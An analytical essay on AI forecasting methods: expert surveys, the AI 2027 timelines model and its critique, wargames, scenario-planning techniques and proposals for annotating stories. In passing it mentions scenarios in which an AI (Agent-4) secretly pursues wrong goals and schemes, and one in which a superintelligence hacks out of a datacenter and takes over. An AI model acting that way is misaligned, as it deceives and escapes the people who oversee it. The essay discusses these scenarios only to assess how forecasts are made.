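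Answering the survey takes about 15 minutes, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In it, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She defends asking anyway, because policymakers act on some guess about the future whether they admit it or not, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

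### A panel that was too cautious

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, asks survey respondents for more effort. Every month, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote more than 460,000 words in total explaining their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

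The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that its panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the experts' median and their 75% point in 2065. These inputs are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single expert holds exactly this view.

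The panel's strict definition explains some of the gap between its forecast and that of *AI 2027*. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. (A footnote in the same post describes the milestone slightly differently, as beating the top human on the vast majority of such tasks.) But Kokotajlo's definition of AGI is about as strict, and in January 2026 his median was the end of 2030, so he and the panel disagree mostly about AI rather than definitions.

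The panel's forecast was plainly too low on one short-range question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what METR's measure of task length, at 80% reliability, would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts would be right only if the record rose by about 10% in the rest of the year, a pace at which it would take nearly five years to double. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours, and the public's median was 3 hours, which the record had already passed.

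The experts also seem to have been cautious in an earlier wave on AI research, covered in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Panelists are under no pressure to predict earlier dates for the reader's benefit, which may be one reason their errors run late while those in *AI 2027* have mostly run early. They may also be reluctant to predict that a steep trend will continue, but we can't tell from a couple of benchmarks why their forecasts were wrong.

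### What a question has to leave out

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people answer questions with probabilities or dates, and the rules for deciding the correct answer are fixed before anyone forecasts. One of its best-known questions is when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To count, a single system must pass a certain kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns correctly at least 90% of the time, do well on the maths section of an American college admissions exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

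Criteria like these stop people from deciding afterwards that a broad resemblance was close enough, as they can with a dated narrative. But they steer attention towards whatever is easy to score. A company could automate most of its own research without ever testing its system on an Atari game, and the question would then stay open after the event people cared about had happened. The central claim of *AI 2027*, that Agent-4 secretly has the wrong goals, would not work as a forecasting question, because nobody could settle it if Agent-4 hid those goals successfully. A list of good questions will therefore include many about revenue, chips and test scores but very few about whether an AI system is loyal.

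The Forecasting Research Institute gets around this in some questions by having the panel vote on the outcome later. This works for almost any question, but it means respondents are forecasting each other's opinions. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would pick each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of that scenario.

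A forecaster who answers 23% might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. In the first case, the forecaster sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result after criticism in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a full explanation of the error. Another critic complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. If that is fair, sceptics had no option they could believe in.

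### The same probabilities, two different futures

Questions asked one at a time also lose the connections between events, which are most of what a story consists of. Suppose forecasters answer two questions. In what year will AI systems take over AI research, and in what year will the major governments begin to inspect each other's datacenters? Both medians come out at the end of 2032, so each event has a 50% chance by then. Here are two sets of beliefs that fit those answers equally well:

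| By the end of 2032 | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research and inspections | 40% | 10% |
| Automated research, no inspections | 10% | 40% |
| Inspections, no automated research | 10% | 40% |
| Neither | 40% | 10% |

Anna expects automated research to frighten governments into inspections. Ben expects inspections to hold back automated research, and expects it to go ahead if governments can't agree to inspect it. Ben gives automated research without inspections four times the probability that Anna does, but on a website that showed only their medians, they would appear to agree about everything.

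Anna and Ben would answer a conditional question differently. Asked how likely inspections are if AI takes over research, Anna would say 80% and Ben 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked such a question. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, while experts in AI forecasting gave 20%. On the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. The report doesn't specify whose estimate rose, but it was presumably the superforecasters', since the experts' was already 20%. If the superforecasters gave the assumption a 30% chance, their two answers would imply a less than 4% chance of such rapid progress if the assumption were false.

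The number of conditional questions grows quickly with the number of events. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, and a complete forecast of them needs 1,023 separate numbers, which is too many to ask of a panel. A story describes one combination and explains why its events would occur together. This gives readers information about how the events depend on each other, but not the probability of that combination or any other.

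### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

A quantitative model can connect events and still give a spread of dates. *AI 2027* came with two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In the simpler one, Lifland and Jurkovic started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and assumed it was doubling about every 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to accelerating growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They then ran thousands of simulations with randomly drawn inputs.

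Titotal went through the code and objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. The time it needs for *n* doublings is:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. On this curve, AI takes less than four years to become able to complete tasks of any length.

The curve also greatly reduces the effect of large disagreements on the forecast. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take a person six weeks, while Lifland thought the tasks would have to take ten years, about 80 times as long. Starting from 15 minutes, AI would need about 10 doublings to reach the first threshold and 16 to reach the second. That would take roughly 45 and 73 months with steady doubling, but 29 and 37 months on the accelerating curve, so the difference shrinks from more than two years to about eight months. These figures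 leave out the speedup the model adds for AI's help with research. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035.

Titotal acknowledged that a curve that eventually reaches infinity can still be a good approximation over a short stretch, but there has to be a reason to use one. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one day to two days. Titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. The original model also had no uncertainty range for the 10%, although few of its inputs mattered more. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was going about two-thirds faster in early 2025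 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%.

The second model, which the team preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then adds time for the remaining gaps. The write-up shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, with an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation used ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen by hand instead of this curve. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and he said the curve had informed his choice. Titotal first called the omission a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the ranges in one of the write-up's tables.

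### The reply that a flawed model is better than none

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and promised corrections. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the criticisms wouldn't move their median much, but later edited this to say the criticisms might. Lifland had meanwhile updated the model, adding uncertainty about the 10% and moving his dates about two years later. The team called its forecast the best available and challenged others to build a better one.

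Titotal wrote that physicists want a model to have either strong theory behind it or a good match with existing data before they base decisions on it, and that this model had neither. Someone who works on AI governance replied that people who ignore the model still act on some picture of the future, usually one in which nothing much changes. In their view, modest precautions make sense if short timelines are even fairly plausible, and most people can undo them if nothing happens.

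The reply is right that nobody can plan without assumptions, but that justifies taking early dates seriously, not using this particular model. Titotal calculates that if METR's long-run trend continues without accelerating, AI will reach Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Those dates could have given people a reason to prepare. Titotal also drew six curves that each fit the past data if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. With only 11 data points, the choice of curve affects the forecast more than the data do, and these six put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

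The team has since replaced these models. The first version of the replacement still relied on METR's task lengths, but its milestone was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also draws on measured speed-ups and company revenue. The team feels somewhat more confident than before, though its forecast dates barely changed.

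### Can a model back up a story that already exists?

A model can be made to fit a story in at least two ways. A modeller who knows the story's date can adjust uncertain inputs until the model produces it, or leave the inputs alone and show only the simulated runs that match. Lifland did something like the second when titotal questioned a graph that the team had been sharing. He plotted the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and they showed that the graph didn't represent the model well. That was an honest use of the method, since the result counted against his own side. But his forecast was so wide that he could have found matching runs for a story set at almost any date, including 2032 or 2045.

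Decent evidence suggests that the team didn't fit the model to the plot. Early versions of the model changed Lifland's mind, which would have been unnecessary if it were built only for show, and his later update moved away from the story's date. The team also published its code, which is how titotal found the faults. With the code, readers can change a starting assumption and see whether the result changes, which they can't do with a plot.

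A weaker influence is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo said that the team would have moved the story if the modelling had made 2027 look implausible, but a model this uncertain could hardly have done so. One of its robustness checks was also unlikely to count against the story. The team assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that the forecast hardly changed when they tried 1.75 and 2.25. All three values are above 1.5, the score that stood for the best human. If the team had tried 1.4, the fitted curve would never have reached human level. A modeller who wants to test a story should have someone who hasn't read it choose the inputs, and should decide in advance which results would make the writers change the date.

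Models also leave out anything without an equation, such as a war or a change of government, unless the modeller makes an adjustment by hand, like the one Lifland made. Readers who see a smooth curve with a shaded range may think the range covers everything that could happen, but it covers only the uncertainty that the modeller put in.

### Essays with a thesis in place of a plot

In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, and argue that the later stages limit the overall pace. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and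 the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades as well.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't need a leading company, a villain or a date for a crisis, and it gives managers, regulators and customers as much attention as *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain. But its examples are also selective. In factories and hospitals, many outsiders have to change what they do before a technology brings benefits, so these examples are much weaker evidence about a company that uses AI for its own research, where *AI 2027* locates the fast change. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they are setting out a worldview and not answering every counterargument. Still, a reader who sees many examples of slow adoption may become as confident of gradual change as a reader of *AI 2027* is of sudden change.

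A forecast of "decades" is also very hard to prove wrong. If AI systems transformed programming by 2028 and little else, supporters of both works could say the result proved them right. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it, all at once. *AI 2040* also mixes forecast and advice, but it labels the advice.

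*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is closer to a guidebook than an essay, with chapters on cities, work, love and death, and no hero or decisive vote. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He then uses standard economics and other established theory to work out how these emulated people, or "ems", would live. Ems are cheap to copy, so wages fall close to the cost of running one. Most ems descend from a small number of very productive humans, and they typically run far faster than a biological brain.

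Hanson's book has no plot, but its predictions still build on one another. At each step he usually chooses the consequence he considers most likely, and a few hundred pages of these are very unlikely to all be right. He also describes a society that has already settled down, even though he thinks the whole era might last only a year or two by human clocks, so he leaves out most of the upheaval of the transition. Ordinary humans, who are retired and live off their investments if they have any, get little attention in most of the book.

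Hanson's book depends more on its first assumption than *AI 2027* does on any single event. Machine learning has since produced very capable AI without brain scans, and if human-level AI arrives that way first, the assumption and much of the book's detail will be wrong. His general method might still work. Competition and cheap copying would affect digital workers of any kind, so some of his argument about wages could apply to AI systems that weren't copied from people.

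### Does thinking in stories make forecasts worse?

The best evidence about how good forecasters reason comes from political forecasting. In *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal about Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* (2022), Karvetski and colleagues used text analysis to study the explanations people wrote during several forecasting tournaments. The most accurate forecasters made more comparisons with similar past cases, paid more attention to the past in general, and more often weighed conflicting considerations. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also shifted explanations in this direction.

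This finding counts only moderately against writing the future one event at a time. Skilled forecasters may write the way they do because they are skilled, so someone who copied their style might gain nothing. The study also didn't separate stories from other explanations, and an account of how three earlier crises unfolded is both a narrative and a comparison with the past. Geopolitical questions have plenty of past cases to compare, such as elections and ceasefires. Superintelligence has none, so forecasters have to argue about which past events resemble it. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose electricity, but Kokotajlo wouldn't.

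Tetlock's exercise with the futures of Canada and Japan came closer to testing stories themselves, but the experts lost accuracy by believing too many scenarios at once. A writer who spends half a year on one story is tempted instead to believe that story too much.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the two ways of reasoning about AI. Epoch AI compared forecasters by what they believed rather than how they reasoned, and those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted what would happen in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

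The experiment would take little effort compared with the forecasts it would test. Researchers could give a few hundred forecasters the same fifty questions about the next year of AI and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would first write a dated story of the year, one would first list similar past cases, and one would answer straight away. Some questions should ask about pairs of events, because writing a story might well help people see which events depend on others, even if it makes their predicted dates less accurate.

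## Keeping the story while limiting its distortions

Someone writing a story has to decide what happens next, and Kokotajlo thinks he learns things that way. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, he gives three examples of ideas that came to him through writing scenarios or acting them out. If he is right, forecasters who gave up stories would lose a source of ideas, so it matters how well the available safeguards limit the distortions.

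### What narrating finds

The first example comes from *What 2026 looks like*. After writing that everyone would be talking to chatbots, Kokotajlo asked himself what would follow, and realised that people would ask the chatbots what they felt and thought. He guessed that companies would train them to give an approved, rather boring answer, and that users would then demand more personality.

The second is his realisation at OpenAI that companies start calling for regulation once they fall behind. Anyone who surveys people on whether AI companies will support regulation treats the companies' interests as fixed, but in a story those interests can change as soon as someone else takes the lead.

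The third is that AI-built lie detectors could make a treaty between rivals enforceable. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander suggests that officials could get around them by deceiving their own president about the real plan and then sending him to take the test. The version in Kokotajlo's exercise partly addresses this by testing each country's whole cabinet, so cheats would have to hide the plan from everyone in the chain of command.

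Each of these ideas links one event to another, and forecasters lose such links when they answer questions one at a time. None of the ideas comes with a probability. The only evidence that Kokotajlo needed a story to think of them is his own account. Someone who spent the same weeks listing each company's incentives might have found the second idea without inventing any events.

### What players add

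A person writing alone has to think for every character, and may let a government do nothing because that makes the plot easier. In a tabletop exercise, someone else plays that government and wants to do well, so they look for moves the writer might have missed.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe the longest published experience with such games on AI in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. On each turn, which covers two years, a team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the branches of a fixed "technology tree". Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and can keep their own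 secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

Some events recurred across games. Teams very often stole each other's model weights or research secrets. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Facilitators nearly always offered a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI on the same turn, whereas *AI 2027* has one clear leader.

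The rules of the 43 games produced some of the results, which limits what the games can show about the future. The designers made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so the finding that governments react too slowly partly repeats a rule. Still, the players could have acted early and mostly didn't. The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to feel that progress might surprise them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the fast pace also kept the geopolitical situation familiar throughout the game. Writers of dated narratives have the same reason to prefer an early crisis. The designers think the games' faster pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate.

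In early versions of the game, the designers tried adding teams that had no AI research of their own and no power to govern it. The designers kept the cast small because these teams could do little and rarely changed the outcome. Such actors may really be powerless, but they would also look powerless in any game where most useful moves involve AI research. The game treats start-ups as outside shocks, although the designers point out that start-ups were building some of the best AI products by 2024.

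Players also bring their own biases. Facilitators noticed that "China" usually behaved more predictably than "America" and took safety at least as seriously. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so this is mainly evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government. The people who designed the game also ran it and wrote up the results, and they filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge all these limitations.

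The games are useful to forecasters as a source of moves and objections, which is roughly how Kokotajlo's team used its own, but much less useful for estimating how often something happens. Game designers can learn more from what they call an "alternative conditions" game, in which they change one condition, such as the speed of progress or the number of governments, and compare what the players decide. If thefts were just as common when progress was slow and each company had three close rivals, the rules would be a less likely explanation.

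### Testing a policy by narrating it

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the same habit to proposals. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next, and whether any character is failing to do something that would obviously serve its interests. If they can't make the story work, the policy probably has a gap.

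While writing *AI 2040*, the team found a mistake in its own plan. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but much of the technology they would need to check on each other didn't exist yet. The team added an earlier crash programme to develop it, which also changed what the team wants governments to do now. Scrutiny worked well here because the mistake was about timing. A list of recommendations can include both a treaty and research on verification without anyone noticing that the research has to start years before the treaty.

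The method can also show that a slogan has no plan behind it. AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern on "beating China" to human-level AI. If America won by a year, it could attack China's AI programme, sell China access, or simply enjoy a year of growth while China caught up. Someone who only wants to "win" hasn't said which of these America should do.

The result depends on the story, though. The AI Futures Project asks what liability laws, which would make companies pay for the harm their AI does, could achieve in October 2027 of *AI 2027*. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly matter to a company caught between Agent-4 and a Chinese rival. The team accepts that someone worried mainly about criminals misusing AI would choose a different story, in which liability might do a lot of good. Testing a policy only against *AI 2027* also means accepting one of the scenario's more doubtful assumptions,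 that an American company is dominant. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends evaluating each strategy across several plausible futures, which is slower but reduces this problem.

A commenter also questioned the rule that characters should follow their interests, because real leaders don't always do so. He thinks President Trump's tariffs and export controls owe more to ego and whim than to his interests. The team had partly anticipated this in a footnote that allows characters to act against their interests if the writer explains why. That standard is reasonable, but it is hard to write a whim into a story without making it look like a plot convenience.

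Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, which the team compares to requiring a builder to submit blueprints with a bid. The team's own proposal, Plan A, passes, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the team gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. They also report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan happens. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids total catastrophe. The adoption estimate isn't very stable, since Kokotajlo had already changed his by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast.

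The team acknowledges that writing the story can make a planner overconfident. A planner who has imagined one future in great detail finds that future easier to picture than the ones nobody wrote. The team calls anchoring on a single scenario "perhaps the biggest risk" of the method.

### Supplements and footnotes

The most obvious safeguard is to publish the forecast next to the story. A narrator can't easily write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", as the AI Futures Project puts it, but the probability can go in a footnote. *AI 2027* has many notes and expandable boxes, as well as five separate forecasts.

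The five supplements only help people who read them. Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people seemed to have missed them, although he thinks they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. He gives no figures, but his impression carries some weight because he had reason to want the supplements noticed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation that built the website, had seen many drafts of the scenario. In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's critique, he wondered whether *AI 2027* would have been better without the supplements, though he valued the story and its expandable boxes. He thought the timelines model was closer to a quick sanity check, but that readers believed it had produced the story. Another commenter agreed, and said that people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that it hadn't.

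Kokotajlo replied that Habryka's account was somewhat accurate but understated the supplements' role. He and Lifland had tried to reconstruct what each one contributed. The computing figures went straight into the scenario, and early work on AI goals largely determined Agent-4's goals. The security forecast mostly confirmed that a theft was likely. The timelines and takeoff models were mainly checks, although the takeoff work also supplied milestones such as the superhuman coder. A member of the team added that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers looked at the model.

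So a supplement can make a story seem better supported than it is. Removing the supplement would be a poor solution, because critics like titotal could no longer check it. It would be better for each supplement to explain at the top how it relates to the story, as Habryka suggested. Readers would then know to check the computing forecast, which fed the plot, before the timelines model, which mostly didn't.

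### Branches and rival scenarios

A second ending reminds readers that the first wasn't inevitable, but the two endings share everything before the fork. Both endings of *AI 2027* include OpenBrain's long lead, the theft of Agent-2 and the discovery that Agent-4 is scheming. If there were, say, an 11% chance of reaching that point roughly as described, the two endings together would cover only 11% of possible futures, and adding ten more at the same fork wouldn't increase that share.

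To cover more possible futures, a writer has to branch the story earlier, preferably at an assumption that the plot needs but the evidence doesn't settle. In 2025 Kokotajlo told Sun that his team was working on two more endings that would branch off sooner, one of them showing the team's policy recommendations. Those recommendations eventually appeared as *AI 2040*, a separate scenario with its own website, which makes it harder to see where the two futures divide.

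Scenarios written by other people can differ entirely from the original, and the team held a contest to attract some. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo described most of the entries as very poor. He marked one down because life in it stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a datacenter and takes over. He may well have been right about its quality, but he was judging plausibility, and a rival scenario is most useful where its author and Kokotajlo disagree about what is plausible. An outside judge, or a promise to regrade the entries in two years, would have made the contest a better check on his team's assumptions.

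Kokotajlo particularly wanted detailed scenarios from people who expect things to go well, but he has found few. He complained that an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave dates for 2025 to 2027 but far too little detail about how AI would be made safe or who would control it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives no dates and, in Kokotajlo's view, simply assumes that the AI is aligned.

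A less ambitious format has worked better for him. His team gives a roomful of people three hours to write a scenario and another hour to read one another's. At one event they taped the scenarios to a wall, from fastest to slowest. Two writers can then look for where their stories first differ. They may agree about the next three years, but after that one may expect an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. Scenarios written in an afternoon are rough, but they come from many people, and nobody has worked on one for half a year and become attached to it.

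### Five futures from nine yes-or-no questions

A more systematic approach is to choose the assumptions before writing any story. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did this for its five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 and published a full account of its method.

Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. A developer is a "clear front-runner" if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The other seven include whether a powerful model's weights are public and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement.

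They then used morphological analysis, a technique that lists every combination of answers and discards the ones that don't make sense. Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The researchers looked for pairs and triplets of answers that shouldn't go together. Ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the list.

Some of these exclusions are almost logically necessary. America can't have both a company that is a year ahead of everyone and a lead over China of less than a year. Others are forecasts, such as the rule against an arms race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research. The researchers didn't think governments would otherwise treat AI as such a high priority. They may be right, but governments have started arms races with less reason, and this rule means every arms race in the set happens in a world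 of fast AI progress.

CFG also left out the combination in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. (The code printed beside this rule has the safeguards failing, which looks like a slip, since CFG meant to keep that case.) A novelist leaves out quiet futures because they are dull, and CFG left this one out because it was less useful. Either way, readers miss the same kind of future, though CFG tells them it was left out.

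The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and wrote them up year by year. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the finished stories as five scenarios with alternative endings. At this stage, the scenarios again had to meet the requirements of storytelling. In the slowest one, "The Plateau", an invented company called FrontierAI, widely seen as the leader, bets in early 2027 on a "final hail-mary training run" with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. If the run disappoints, the chief executive makes an offhand remark about an "AI winter", shares plunge, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and useful everyday tool. If it succeeds, a rival called OmniAI releases a similar model with safeguards, a group of researchers breaks them, and automated hacking spreads around the world.

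The outcome therefore depends on one composite company and one dramatic experiment, though the nine questions required neither. Progress could equally have slowed over a dozen disappointing runs at six companies. The two endings also pair success with chaos and failure with calm. Neither shows the run succeeding while OmniAI's safeguards hold, which is roughly the future the researchers had removed from their list.

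In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, scenarios with similar early years share the same opening text until they diverge. The researchers gave each scenario a memorable name, and they considered attaching probabilities but decided against it. They say they chose the scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought. That is a legitimate aim, but Tetlock's experts came to believe too much in every future they imagined, and five vivid scenarios without probabilities could have the same effect on policymakers.

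Outside reviewers did correct one dramatic assumption in the first draft, that an arms race would end in open conflict. They suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, and the researchers wrote both. But the 20 reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the researchers drew on *What 2026 looks like* for ideas and on *AI 2027* for estimates of the largest possible training runs. Any resemblance between CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

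The British government's science office, GO-Science, used a similar procedure for *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining six uncertainties into five narratives. Its staff left out any response by the British government so that officials could test policies against each future. This omission would be a distortion in a forecast, since nobody in that government would predict that it will do nothing until 2030. *AI Scenarios 2030* states the omission and the reason for it, so readers can allow for it.

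### One passage, annotated

Authors can do the same for individual claims in a story. The "Late 2025" chapter of *AI 2027* introduces its main character with the sentence "OpenBrain is building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen." The table compares that sentence and the next few with what the authors have said elsewhere.

| The story's version | The authors' stated belief | Reason for any difference |
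|---|---|---|
| It is late 2025 | Their forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than what follows | No difference |
| OpenBrain is building the biggest datacenters ever | The same; the computing figures come from their separate forecast | No difference |
| The leading company is called OpenBrain | Some real company will lead | They didn't want to single one out |
| Its competitors are 3–9 months behind | They "imagine" this gap, and give no odds that it will last | None given; in February 2026 they put the real gap at 0–2 months |
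| Agent-0 is the latest of a few numbered models | Companies will release models more often than the story shows | They left out minor releases for brevity |

Most rows are reassuring because AI 2027 discloses the changed name and the skipped releases. The fourth row matters most to the plot, but AI 2027 says the least about it. A full annotation would have given an estimated probability that one company would stay at least three months ahead until October 2027, and said whether the scenario would still have had a single leader if it hadn't been written as a story. If the estimate had been, say, 30%, readers would have known from the start to treat OpenBrain's dominance as a storytelling convenience.

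A note might also need to cover other details in the scenario. Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that the team wasn't at all confident he would run. The story needed a president, and Vance was their best guess. The team also argued about whether to give AI superhuman powers of persuasion. By Alexander's account, they "weakly" predicted these powers, knowing that the rest of the scenario would change little without them. Superintelligent AI also transforms industry in about a year. Kokotajlo and the other forecasters defend that claim but Alexander doubts it, so a note would have to name who believes it.

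Notes also need dates, because authors change their minds faster than they rewrite stories. Soon after publication, a reader of the LessWrong edition of *AI 2027* complained that the story overrated AI's programming ability in mid-2025, which it places at the bottom of the professional range. One of the authors was inclined to agree and suggested lowering it to the amateur range. By July 2026, according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A dated note beside the month the story gives for that milestone would record such a change without moving any events.

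The plot of *AI 2027* depends on perhaps a dozen claims, including the leader's advantage, the theft, the discovery of Agent-4's scheming and the leak. Most other sentences don't need notes, and annotating every one would make the story unreadable. Notes on the dozen claims would fit on a page, and readers would be more likely to see them if that page came before the first chapter.
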